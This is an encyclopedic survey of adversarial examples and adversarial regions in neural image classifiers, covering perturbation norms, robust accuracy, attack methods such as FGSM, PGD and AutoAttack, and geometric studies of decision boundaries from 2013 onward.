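# Adversarial regions: inputs that look right to people but are misclassified by a neural network

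## What an adversarial region is

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations. These operations use adjustable numbers, often millions of them, which a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Neural networks label new photographs very accurately, but changing the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by too little for people to notice can make the network return a different label. Researchers have studied this kind of mistake intensively since 2013. An input that people would classify correctly but the network misclassifies is called an adversarial example. An adversarial region is a connected part of the space of possible images that consists of such inputs.

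### Images as points

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, holds grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 brightness values. If each value is treated as a coordinate, the image is a single point in a space of 784 dimensions. Colour images need three values per pixel, so the 32-by-32 photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as frogs and trucks, are points in 3,072 dimensions. The set of all possible points is called the input space. Most of these points look like static, because random brightness values almost never form a recognisable image, but a classifier assigns labels to them too.

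The network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Because it gives every possible input a label, a trained classifier divides the whole input space into labelled regions, and the region for one class may consist of many scattered pieces. The decision boundary is the surface where the highest-scoring class changes.

Adversarial inputs form regions rather than isolated points because the network's scores change continuously with the input. If the wrong class leads by any margin at one point, it also leads at every point close enough. The region may be very small, though. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, and if the region is narrower than the step between two levels, it may contain no second image that a file could store. Continuity doesn't determine how wide the regions are or how near they come to ordinary photographs, so both need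 investigation.

### Measuring a change

A perturbation is a change added to an input, and a norm measures its size as a single number. For example, an image of a digit might have 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and a perturbation might change three of them by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2. The L0 norm counts the changed values, which gives 3. The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the size of the largest change, 0.2. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which gives √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3.

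The choice of norm can determine which of two changes counts as larger. Suppose someone instead shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight brightness levels (8/255, or about 0.031). Compared with the three-pixel change, this shift is about a sixth as large in L∞, nearly six times as large in L2 (about 1.74), and about a thousand times as large in L0.

Researchers usually fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation they allow under a stated norm. For CIFAR-10 the customary budget is 8/255 in L∞. The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves it across the decision boundary. It is the most direct measure of how sensitive a network is around that input, but it is hard to compute. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scans, attributes this difficulty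 to the non-linearity and high dimension of modern networks, and says this is why people search within a fixed budget instead. A successful search proves that the boundary lies within the budget, but a failed search proves very little about where it is.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation tried within the budget. With a perfect search, it would equal the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds ε. Real searches miss some perturbations that cause errors, so a better attack can only lower a published figure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every network, therefore lists the best-known value beside the standard one. For one entry, the figure fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added perturbations made for a related network. Some papers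 instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct inputs that an attack causes the network to misclassify. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives robust accuracy as ordinary accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. For example, if a network classifies 90% of images correctly and the attack succeeds on 40% of those, its robust accuracy is 54%.

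Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. At each step the training procedure looks, within the budget around each training image, for the perturbation that makes the network's loss as large as possible, the loss being a number that grows as the output gets more wrong. It then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed image. In symbols, for an image x with true class y, a perturbation δ and network parameters θ, the aim is

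min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images but lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. They averaged 87.49% ordinary accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and their ordinary accuracy was about 7.6 percentage points below that of undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

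### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whether a perturbed input counts as a failure depends on what one compares the network's new output with, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by that choice. Under the *prediction change* definition, the new output differs from the network's output on the original input. Under *error region*, it differs from the true class of the new input. Under *corrupted instance*, it differs from the true class of the original input. A handwritten 3 is enough to make them come apart:

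| Original image | Altered image | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 3, output "3" | still a 3, output "8" | counts | counts | counts |
| a 3, output "8" | still a 3, output "3" | counts | no | no |
| a 3, output "3" | now a 5, output "3" | no | counts | no |
| a 3, output "5" | now a 5, output "5" | no | no | counts |
| a 3, output "3" | now a 5, output "5" | counts | no | counts |

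Even when a network labels both the 3 and the 5 correctly, the pair counts as a failure under every definition except error region. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The inputs are strings of bits, and the true class is the parity of certain chosen bits, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are 1. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true class, so a classifier that uses the true rule fails on every input under the corrupted instance definition.

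The gap can also make a poor classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues analysed rules that take a random string of bits and answer yes only when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and the learned rule checks 40. About half of the learned rule's bits start at 0, so changing its answer takes about 20 flips on average, which makes it very robust under the prediction-change definition. Under the error-region definition, five flips are always enough to cause an error. Switching on the true rule's 4 bits makes the right answer yes, while the learned rule typically still returns no.

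Both groups prefer the error-region definition, and in principle they seem right, because it is the only one of the three under which a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. But it requires the true class of every perturbed input, and those inputs are usually unlabelled. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) makes this point and adopts the corrupted-instance definition. Papers still use different definitions. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defines an adversarial example by a change in prediction alone, while Jung and Szyller's *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) compares the output with the original input's true class.

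### The assumption that a small change keeps the class

For photographs, the choice of definition rarely matters in practice, because nearly everyone assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity". If it holds, the error region and corrupted instance definitions are equivalent. If the network also classified the original input correctly, the prediction change definition is equivalent to both. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues judge that both assumptions approximately hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations.

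Some measurements support the assumption. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, about seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. In MNIST it was 0.737, compared with a limit of 0.1.

This is reassuring but indirect, because the nearest image that people would label differently may not be in any dataset. On MNIST, the assumption fails at 0.3, a budget for which researchers had been training robust networks, even though differently labelled digits in the dataset are at least 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 100 test digits by at most 0.3 with an automated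 method, and at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new class for 21 of them. At 0.4, with edits made by hand, that happened for 88% of the images. The assumption looks much safer for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the margin is not enormous, since Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers.

Choosing a better norm does not remove the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch next to two altered copies at the same L2 distance from it. One copy has a pineapple in place of the bird, and the other has added random noise too faint for people to see. They also prove that a distance that always placed images closer to others of their own class than to images of another class would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

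### Unchanged, ambiguous and changed images

An altered image that the network labels differently from people may look just like the original. In that case the error is entirely the network's. Adversarial regions, in the usual sense, consist of images like this.

A small perturbation may also change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, a small perturbation in L0. Networks trained to ignore small perturbations still labeled it a 3. This is also a misclassification, but it happens because the network is too insensitive to the change, whereas the usual kind happens because the network is too sensitive. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other.

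People may also disagree about what an image shows. The judges reached no consensus on some of the altered digits. The formal framework of Tramèr and colleagues includes a "garbage class" for images that nobody can label, and Diochnos and colleagues point to images so confusing that "I do not know" is a plausible human answer. Such an image has no settled true class, so it would be a stretch to say the network misclassified it.

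*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) includes this distinction in its definition, under which a perturbation is adversarial only if it changes the network's output but not that of a reference classifier. If people are the reference, only images that they still assign to the original class count. An adversarial region can therefore end in two ways. Moving outward from a misclassified image, one may cross the decision boundary back to the correct label, or one may reach images that people no longer recognise as the original class. A computer can locate the decision boundary, but people have to judge where images stop being recognisable.

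### What accuracy on a test set leaves out

Test accuracy is the share of held-out images that a network labels correctly. Each image is a single point in the space of possible inputs, and the score gives almost no information about the inputs around it. Gourdeau and colleagues give a very simple example. One rule returns the first bit of an input and another returns the second, and in the data the two bits are always equal. Both rules score 100% on any test set drawn from this data. Flipping either bit makes the rules disagree, so one of them must be wrong on that input, but more data of the same kind would not show which.

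Photographs leave far more room for adversarial regions. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8/255, each can take up to 17 levels. The ball around a single photograph can therefore contain as many as 17^3072 different 8-bit images, a number with 3,780 digits. A decision boundary can pass on the correct side of all 10,000 test images and still cut through the ball around each one.

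Ordinary training produces adversarial regions. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a conventionally trained network labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255, so practically every image it gets right has an adversarial example within the budget. The top-ranked network has a test accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The conventionally trained network is therefore about one point ahead on test accuracy, even though it is far less robust.

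Robust accuracy is also an average, so it can hide large differences in how far images lie from a decision boundary. Jung and Szyller picked 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images that seemed to lie near a boundary and gave each the label of its most likely wrong class. They then trained a network adversarially on the whole set and searched around the relabelled images for perturbations that would restore the original label. Within 8/255, the search succeeded for 91.10% of the relabelled images that the network had learned, while an ordinary attack on correctly classified images succeeded 36.82% of the time. Yet the network's robust accuracy on the standard test set had hardly changed. Deliberately wrong labels are an artificial weakness, so the experiment is poor evidence about how many ordinary photographs lie this close to a boundary.

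## 2013 to 2015: isolated pockets or broad regions

### The first search

Research on adversarial regions began with a search for the nearest mistake. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image x and chose a wrong label l. They then looked for the smallest change r, measured in L2, that would make the network return l for x + r while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a substitute:

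c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The first term penalises large changes, and the second shrinks as the output moves towards the wrong label. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the slope and estimates how the slope changes. Then they repeated the search with different values of c to keep the change as small as possible.

This produced a very close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Some were small networks for MNIST digits. Another was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The largest, QuocNet, had about a billion parameters and had learned from around ten million YouTube images.

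"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured the size of a change as its root-mean-square value per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two MNIST networks with test errors of about 1.6%, the average change that caused a misclassification was 0.058 and 0.065. For AlexNet it was 0.0065 over 64 examples, which is less than two steps on a 256-level brightness scale. A linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights needed a larger average change, 0.14, but it also misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits.

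Random changes did far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, an independent random number drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel. Adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 had made the MNIST network misclassify every image, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 led to an error rate of 5%. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, yet the network still labeled 51% of them correctly.

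This contrast explains why Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. They wanted to explain how networks could do well on test images yet misclassify an input very close to each one. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable but "dense (much like the rational numbers)". Every point on a line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a point picked at random has probability zero of being rational. They offered this as a guess and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

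The comparison can't be literally true, because the network's scores change continuously, so adversarial examples come in regions. The open question was whether those regions were tiny or large.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, so a tiny change to the image could in principle cause an enormous change in the output. But a large upper limit does not show that any adversarial example exists.

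### Many small changes along one direction

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks misclassify these inputs because the networks are too linear. This was a much simpler explanation than the earlier one, in which people had speculated that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the score by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change to its pixel. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score increases most when every pixel with a positive weight is raised by ε and every pixel with a negative weight is lowered by ε. With n pixels and weights of average absolute value m, this increase is ε·m·n.

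For example, take an MNIST image with 784 pixels and weights that all have size 0.05, some positive and some negative. Changing one pixel by 0.03, or about eight brightness levels, shifts the score by 0.0015. If every pixel changes by this amount in the same direction as the sign of its weight, the shifts add up to 784 × 0.0015 = 1.18. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about √784 × 0.0015 = 0.04.

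Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, so they are the same size under every norm, but the coordinated one moves the score 28 times as far as the noise typically does. That ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 380 for a colour photograph of 221 by 221 pixels. More pixels therefore make a network more vulnerable to a coordinated change of a given size per pixel, and widen the gap between coordinated changes and noise.

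### What the linear account predicts about size

Suppose the correct class in this example leads by 0.5. The aligned perturbation moves the score by 1.18, so the image would still cross the decision boundary if the perturbation had the wrong sign at 225 of the 784 pixels. An enormous number of perturbations meet this condition, and they are not isolated from one another, because they all lie on the same side of a flat boundary. Yet fewer than one in 10³⁰ random sign patterns would shift the score by at least 0.5.

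An adversarial region can therefore be broad even though random sampling almost never finds it. The noise tests of 2013 showed that adversarial examples are rare among random changes, which is consistent with both isolated pockets and broad regions.

Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that the regions are large. They argued that a perturbation only has to point broadly along the slope of the loss and be large enough, so adversarial examples fill "broad subspaces". They moved an MNIST image of a 4 back and forth along one adversarial direction and plotted the ten class scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over long unbroken stretches. This is decent evidence against fine pockets along that line, but not much evidence about how wide the region is in other directions. Towards the ends of the line, the images also stopped looking like digits.

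Later theory supports the argument about noise. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that random noise is very unlikely to reveal a classifier's instability when an image lies close to a locally flat boundary in a high-dimensional space. Training on noise doesn't help much either. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, training with large random perturbations left networks about as easy to attack and much less accurate. In earlier MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images, and two networks trained on random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the figure to 17.9%.

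The claim that networks are linear around an image has held up less well. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into pieces and the scores are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version were not in the same piece, and that the network was more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. The result does rule out strict linearity, but small effects can still add up across many pieces if the slope keeps roughly the same direction from one to the next, and attacks based on the linear account work.

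### From one step to many

The linear account also suggested a much cheaper attack than the one from 2013. A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to adjust parameters, can also give the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method computes this slope once, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

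x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the most damaging perturbation within the size limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the perturbation raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, a single step with ε = 0.1 made a deep network misclassify 87.15% of test images, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. On ImageNet, changing each pixel value by about one brightness level made a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

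A single step works badly when the slope changes along the way, so it is better to take many small steps and recompute the slope after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard method, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small signed step, and then projects the result back into the budget. In L∞, projection means clipping. If a pixel's original value is 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, a step that would take it to 0.54 leaves it at 0.53. The attack repeats the step and projection until the loss stops rising, then often begins again from another random point.

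Mądry and colleagues used the restarts to study what lies around an image. From 100,000 starting points around each of several images, the searches ended at almost the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. So the search was finding many separate peaks, which doesn't fit the idea of one rare pocket per image. Halfway between two peaks, the loss was lower but still well above the loss at a random point.

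From this they conjectured that no attack using only slopes would find much better peaks than PGD, though they said that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. So far the conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. A much more varied attack later lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04% on their CIFAR-10 network and from 89.62% to 88.50% on their MNIST network.

### Smallest perturbations and attack ensembles

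PGD searches for the worst point within a fixed budget. Other attacks estimate the distance to the boundary, as the 2013 search did. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains one called DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the distance to the boundary with every other class, and moves the image to the nearest boundary. In the worked example above, with a lead of 0.5, that distance would be 0.5 / (784 × 0.05), or about 0.013 per pixel in L∞. Real boundaries are curved, so DeepFool recalculates from the new point and repeats until the label changes. It ran more than 30 times faster than the 2013 method and found slightly smaller perturbations. Its perturbations were about a fifth of the size of those from the fast gradient sign method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about a tenth on ImageNet.

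A more recent method of this type, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), adds random restarts. After finding an adversarial example, it can restart from a random point half as far from the original image as that example, and search more of the surrounding area for a closer one.

Any one of these methods can fail badly on a particular network, so researchers now run several. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions, and both shorten their steps automatically when progress stalls. The third is the fast adaptive boundary attack. The fourth, Square Attack, searches by making random changes and doesn't use slopes. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail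 on it.

AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of 49 networks from published defences. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The test excluded networks whose output was random. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of minimum-distance attacks, which give a curve of robust accuracy against budget instead of a value at one ε. They compared each ensemble with the best result any attack in their pool had found for each image. They also tested the ensembles on 13 networks they had not used to design them. The largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 in L1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), 12 in L2 and 10 in L∞. The gains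 in L∞ were small because AutoAttack was already within two per cent of the best known curve.

The choice of the budget ε made more difference. Moving it away from the usual L2 value for CIFAR-10 shifted 17 of 20 networks by at least five places in the ranking. A network can apparently have few adversarial examples very close to its test images and many a little further out, or the reverse.

### Why a failed attack proves little

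A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial input. As Scionis and colleagues point out, high robust accuracy may therefore reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

A weak attack can make a vulnerable network look like an outstanding defence. When Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 network using PGD with the usual loss, the network still classified 89.48% of test images correctly. That attack had missed many adversarial examples, because PGD with a different loss reduced the figure to zero.

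Such failures often happen because the slope gives the search no useful direction. If a network assigns a probability extremely close to 1 to the correct class, the computer can round the slope of the usual loss down to zero. On another CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein got the attack working again by dividing all the class scores by a constant, which changes no labels and so leaves the adversarial regions where they were.

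The design of some defences makes slopes unusable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without mathematical guarantees from a leading conference. Seven relied on this effect, through operations with no proper slope, randomness, or computations so long that the slope vanished or exploded. With attacks adapted to each, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

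They also listed signs that something is wrong with an attack, such as random search finding adversarial examples where a gradient attack does not, or an attack with an unlimited budget still failing on some images. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing such checks doesn't prove robustness, because unusable gradients don't always produce the listed signs. Ruling out adversarial examples within a budget requires verification.

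### Probing the regions with noise

These attacks reveal little about how far an adversarial region extends. To test this directly, Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to adversarial images and checked whether the network still gave them the wrong label. If an adversarial image lies in a tiny pocket, even slight noise should remove the wrong label.

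They used three classifiers. Logistic regression is a linear method, and the other two are deep convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

| Classifier | Images | Ordinary error | Average standard deviation of the distortion, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | about 7.5% | 18.3 |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | 0.8% | 23.0 |
| OverFeat | ImageNet | 14.2% (correct label not in the top five) | 1.9 |

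They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier, using a minimum-distance search similar to the one Szegedy and colleagues used. On MNIST they drew 125 correctly classified digits and gave each a random wrong label as its target. On ImageNet they took 25 photographs, five from each of five classes such as bananas and volcanoes, and gave each photograph five wrong labels as targets, including lemur and safe.

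For each image, they measured the variance of the distortion that had made it adversarial, then added Gaussian noise with between 1/32 and 32 times that variance. At each noise level they made 100 noisy copies of the adversarial image and 100 of its original, and recorded whether the classifier gave each copy the original label, the adversarial label or another one.

Tabacof and Valle found that the adversarial images were not isolated points. They had to add noise much stronger than the adversarial distortion to push every noisy copy out of the region, most clearly on ImageNet. The original images were considerably more stable than the adversarial ones, and on both deep networks they withstood the noise remarkably well. Logistic regression differed slightly from the convolutional network on the same digits. More of its adversarial images returned to the correct label under slight noise,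 but more kept the wrong label under strong noise.

Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images occupy relatively dense regions, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues' view over the idea that these images lie in isolated pockets. They were less convinced that linearity is the cause, since logistic regression seemed no more vulnerable than the deep network on MNIST. That comparison is weak evidence because it covered only two classifiers and the distortions varied widely from image to image. ImageNet images also needed much smaller distortions than MNIST images. The linear account would predict this difference, because OverFeat takes 146,523 pixel values as input and the MNIST classifiers take only 784.

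### All or nothing on ImageNet

On ImageNet, when the noise had about the same variance as the distortion, the 100 noisy copies in nearly every case either all kept the label of the image they started from or all lost it, a pattern not visible in the averages. On MNIST, there were many more cases in which only some of the copies kept the label.

Part of this follows from the number of dimensions. Noise with the same variance as the distortion moves an image about as far, in L2, as the distortion did, but in a random direction. For OverFeat, typically only about 1/380 of that distance is towards or away from any one flat boundary. The noise will therefore almost never push an original image across the boundary, or bring back an adversarial image that lies even slightly beyond it.

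But a single flat boundary cannot explain the cases where all the copies lost the adversarial label. Noise centred on an adversarial image should leave at least half of the copies on the wrong side of such a boundary, however close the image is to it. In those cases, the boundary probably curves around the image, or several boundaries meet nearby. So the ImageNet results suggest that some adversarial images lie in broad regions and others in narrow ones.

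The type of noise also mattered on ImageNet. The adversarial distortions contained more extreme pixel changes than Gaussian noise does. Tabacof and Valle made noise with the same variance by drawing from the distortions' own pixel values and scattering them at random over the image. This noise changed more labels than Gaussian noise did. On MNIST the two types had similar effects. Neither type reproduced the way neighbouring pixels change together in an adversarial distortion.

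### What noise cannot reveal

The probe can miss a boundary very close to an image if the boundary lies in a direction that the 100 random samples don't cover. The original images kept their labels under strong noise, even though every one of them had a known adversarial example nearby. The samples also don't show whether the misclassified copies are connected, because nobody checked the images between them.

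Comparing the two kinds of image is also tricky because the search looks for the smallest distortion, so it tends to stop just past the boundary, while the original lies further from it. The adversarial image's lower stability may therefore partly reflect where in the region the search stopped. At the highest noise level, the typical change to an MNIST pixel was more than 100 brightness levels, so some digits may no longer have had a clear true class. Tabacof and Valle did not ask people to label the noisy images.

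Later experiments also found adversarial images less stable than their originals. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also measured the curvature of the loss, which was on average about ten times as high around adversarial images as around the originals. The paper traces this to the optimisation that produces adversarial images. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) sampled much more finely, drawing 1,000 noisy copies at each of 100 noise levels around an MNIST image of a 1 and an adversarial version aimed at 0. The original was very stable and the adversarial version was not.

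Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, reduced the probe to a single number, the lowest noise strength at which fewer than 70% of an image's noisy copies keep its label. Adversarial images scored significantly lower than natural ones on both MNIST and ImageNet. Bell and colleagues designed the measure to ignore rare exceptions because they wanted the broad shape of an image's surroundings. A thin adversarial region next to a natural image would therefore barely change the score. From 2016, researchers developed other methods to find how many directions such a region extends in.

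## From 2016: measuring the region around a single image

Noise tests sample the typical surroundings of an image, so they easily miss an adversarial region. From 2016, researchers measured the decision boundary around single images directly. They measured how far away the boundary is, in how many mutually perpendicular directions it is nearby, and how it curves between those directions.

They counted only perpendicular directions because a slightly rotated adversarial perturbation usually works too, so counting every rotated copy would mean little. Two perturbations are perpendicular if multiplying their changes to each pixel value and adding up the products gives zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at most 3,072 directions can be perpendicular to one another.

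### The square-root law

If the boundary is flat, a random perturbation in d dimensions typically has to be about √d times as long as the worst one to cross it. Suppose the boundary lies at an L2 distance D from the image. The worst perturbation goes straight at the boundary and has length D. If a step of length 1 in some other direction brings the image only c closer to the boundary, a perturbation in that direction must have length D/c. The squares of a unit step's components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random step favours no axis, so c is typically about 1/√d and D/c is about D√d.

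In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a random perturbation has to be about 55 times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label. If the shortest one has an L2 length of 0.1, it changes each pixel value by about 0.0018 on average, less than half a brightness level. A random perturbation would need a length of about 5.5, or 25 brightness levels per value, which is plainly visible. The factor varies a lot by direction. With a single flat boundary, half of all random directions need more than 82 times the boundary distance, and one in twenty needs less than 28 times.

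Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already described this gap for linear classifiers. A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it in two ways. They allowed curved boundaries, and they considered an attacker who may choose the best perturbation, but only from a random subspace, meaning all the combinations of m randomly drawn directions. The perturbation then has to be about √(d/m) times the boundary distance. For CIFAR-10 this gives:

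| Random directions the attacker may combine | Length needed, as a multiple of the boundary distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 31 (1% of the dimensions) | 10 |
| 768 (a quarter) | 2 |
| 3,072 (all) | 1 |

An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an attacker who can use all of them would need, and it may still be too faint to see.

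For curved boundaries, their proof needs the curvature to be small. At each boundary point, they fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary between the two classes. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10, the proof requires that radius to be more than 15,000 times the boundary distance, so the boundary has to be almost flat.

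Real networks still follow the law closely. Fawzi and colleagues tested four, one on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each measurement. For subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension, the perturbations were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times as long as the formula predicts. They couldn't calculate the boundary's curvature in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through it. The slices were nearly flat, except at corners where the boundaries of two classes meet.

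They also built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. A combination of these words, too faint to notice, made a network label the image a pineapple. Written words aren't random directions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, but the result suggests that even a quite odd set of directions can contain a perturbation that causes misclassification.

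The law also fits the noise tests of 2013 reasonably well. For the MNIST network with an average distortion of 0.058, it predicts errors at a noise level of about 1.6, and in the tests, noise with a standard deviation of 1 already caused errors on about half of the digits. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) later derived similar results for other kinds of noise, including noise that affects few pixels and noise in which neighbouring pixels change together.

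### Counting perpendicular directions

The square-root law gives the distance to the boundary in a random direction, but not how many directions an attacker could choose from. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) derived a limit on that number from the gradient g of the loss at the image, the L2 budget ε, and the increase in loss γ needed to cause a misclassification.

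If the loss is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation r raises it by g·r. The aim is to find as many perpendicular perturbations r₁, …, r_k as possible, each no longer than ε and each raising the loss by at least γ. Let uᵢ be the direction of rᵢ, scaled to length 1. Then g·uᵢ is the part of the gradient that lies along that direction, and it must be at least γ/ε. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these parts can't add up to more than the squared length of the gradient:

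k · (γ/ε)² ≤ (g·u₁)² + … + (g·u_k)² ≤ ‖g‖².

Therefore

k ≤ (ε‖g‖/γ)²,

and k can't exceed the number of dimensions either. An attacker can reach the largest whole number that this allows by arranging the directions evenly around the gradient, like the ribs of a half-open umbrella around its handle. Each rib then has a share 1/√k of the gradient.

For example, suppose a full-length step along the gradient would raise the loss five times as much as necessary. Then full-length steps in 25 mutually perpendicular directions can each raise it just enough. Doubling the maximum length would allow 100 such directions.

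The two results describe the same geometry. For a flat boundary at distance D, γ is ‖g‖D, so the limit becomes (ε/D)². The limit reaches d, the full number of dimensions, when ε is √d times D. Random perturbations also typically start to cause misclassification at this length.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the construction on MNIST with a generous L2 budget of 5, about three times the average distance to the boundary that they measured along the adversarial direction on one undefended network. On a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 successful perpendicular perturbations per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. On a convolutional network, they found 15.18 per image on average, of which 2.24 also fooled a second network.

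They then drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by each image's successful directions. These fooled the fully connected network 99% of the time and the convolutional one 80% of the time. So the networks also misclassify most points between those directions, as one would expect if each image had a single broad adversarial region.

Another of their searches covered only the part of input space around each image where the network is exactly linear. It found an average of 2.58 perpendicular directions. Most of the 44 must therefore lead out of that part, and the straight-line estimate still works beyond it.

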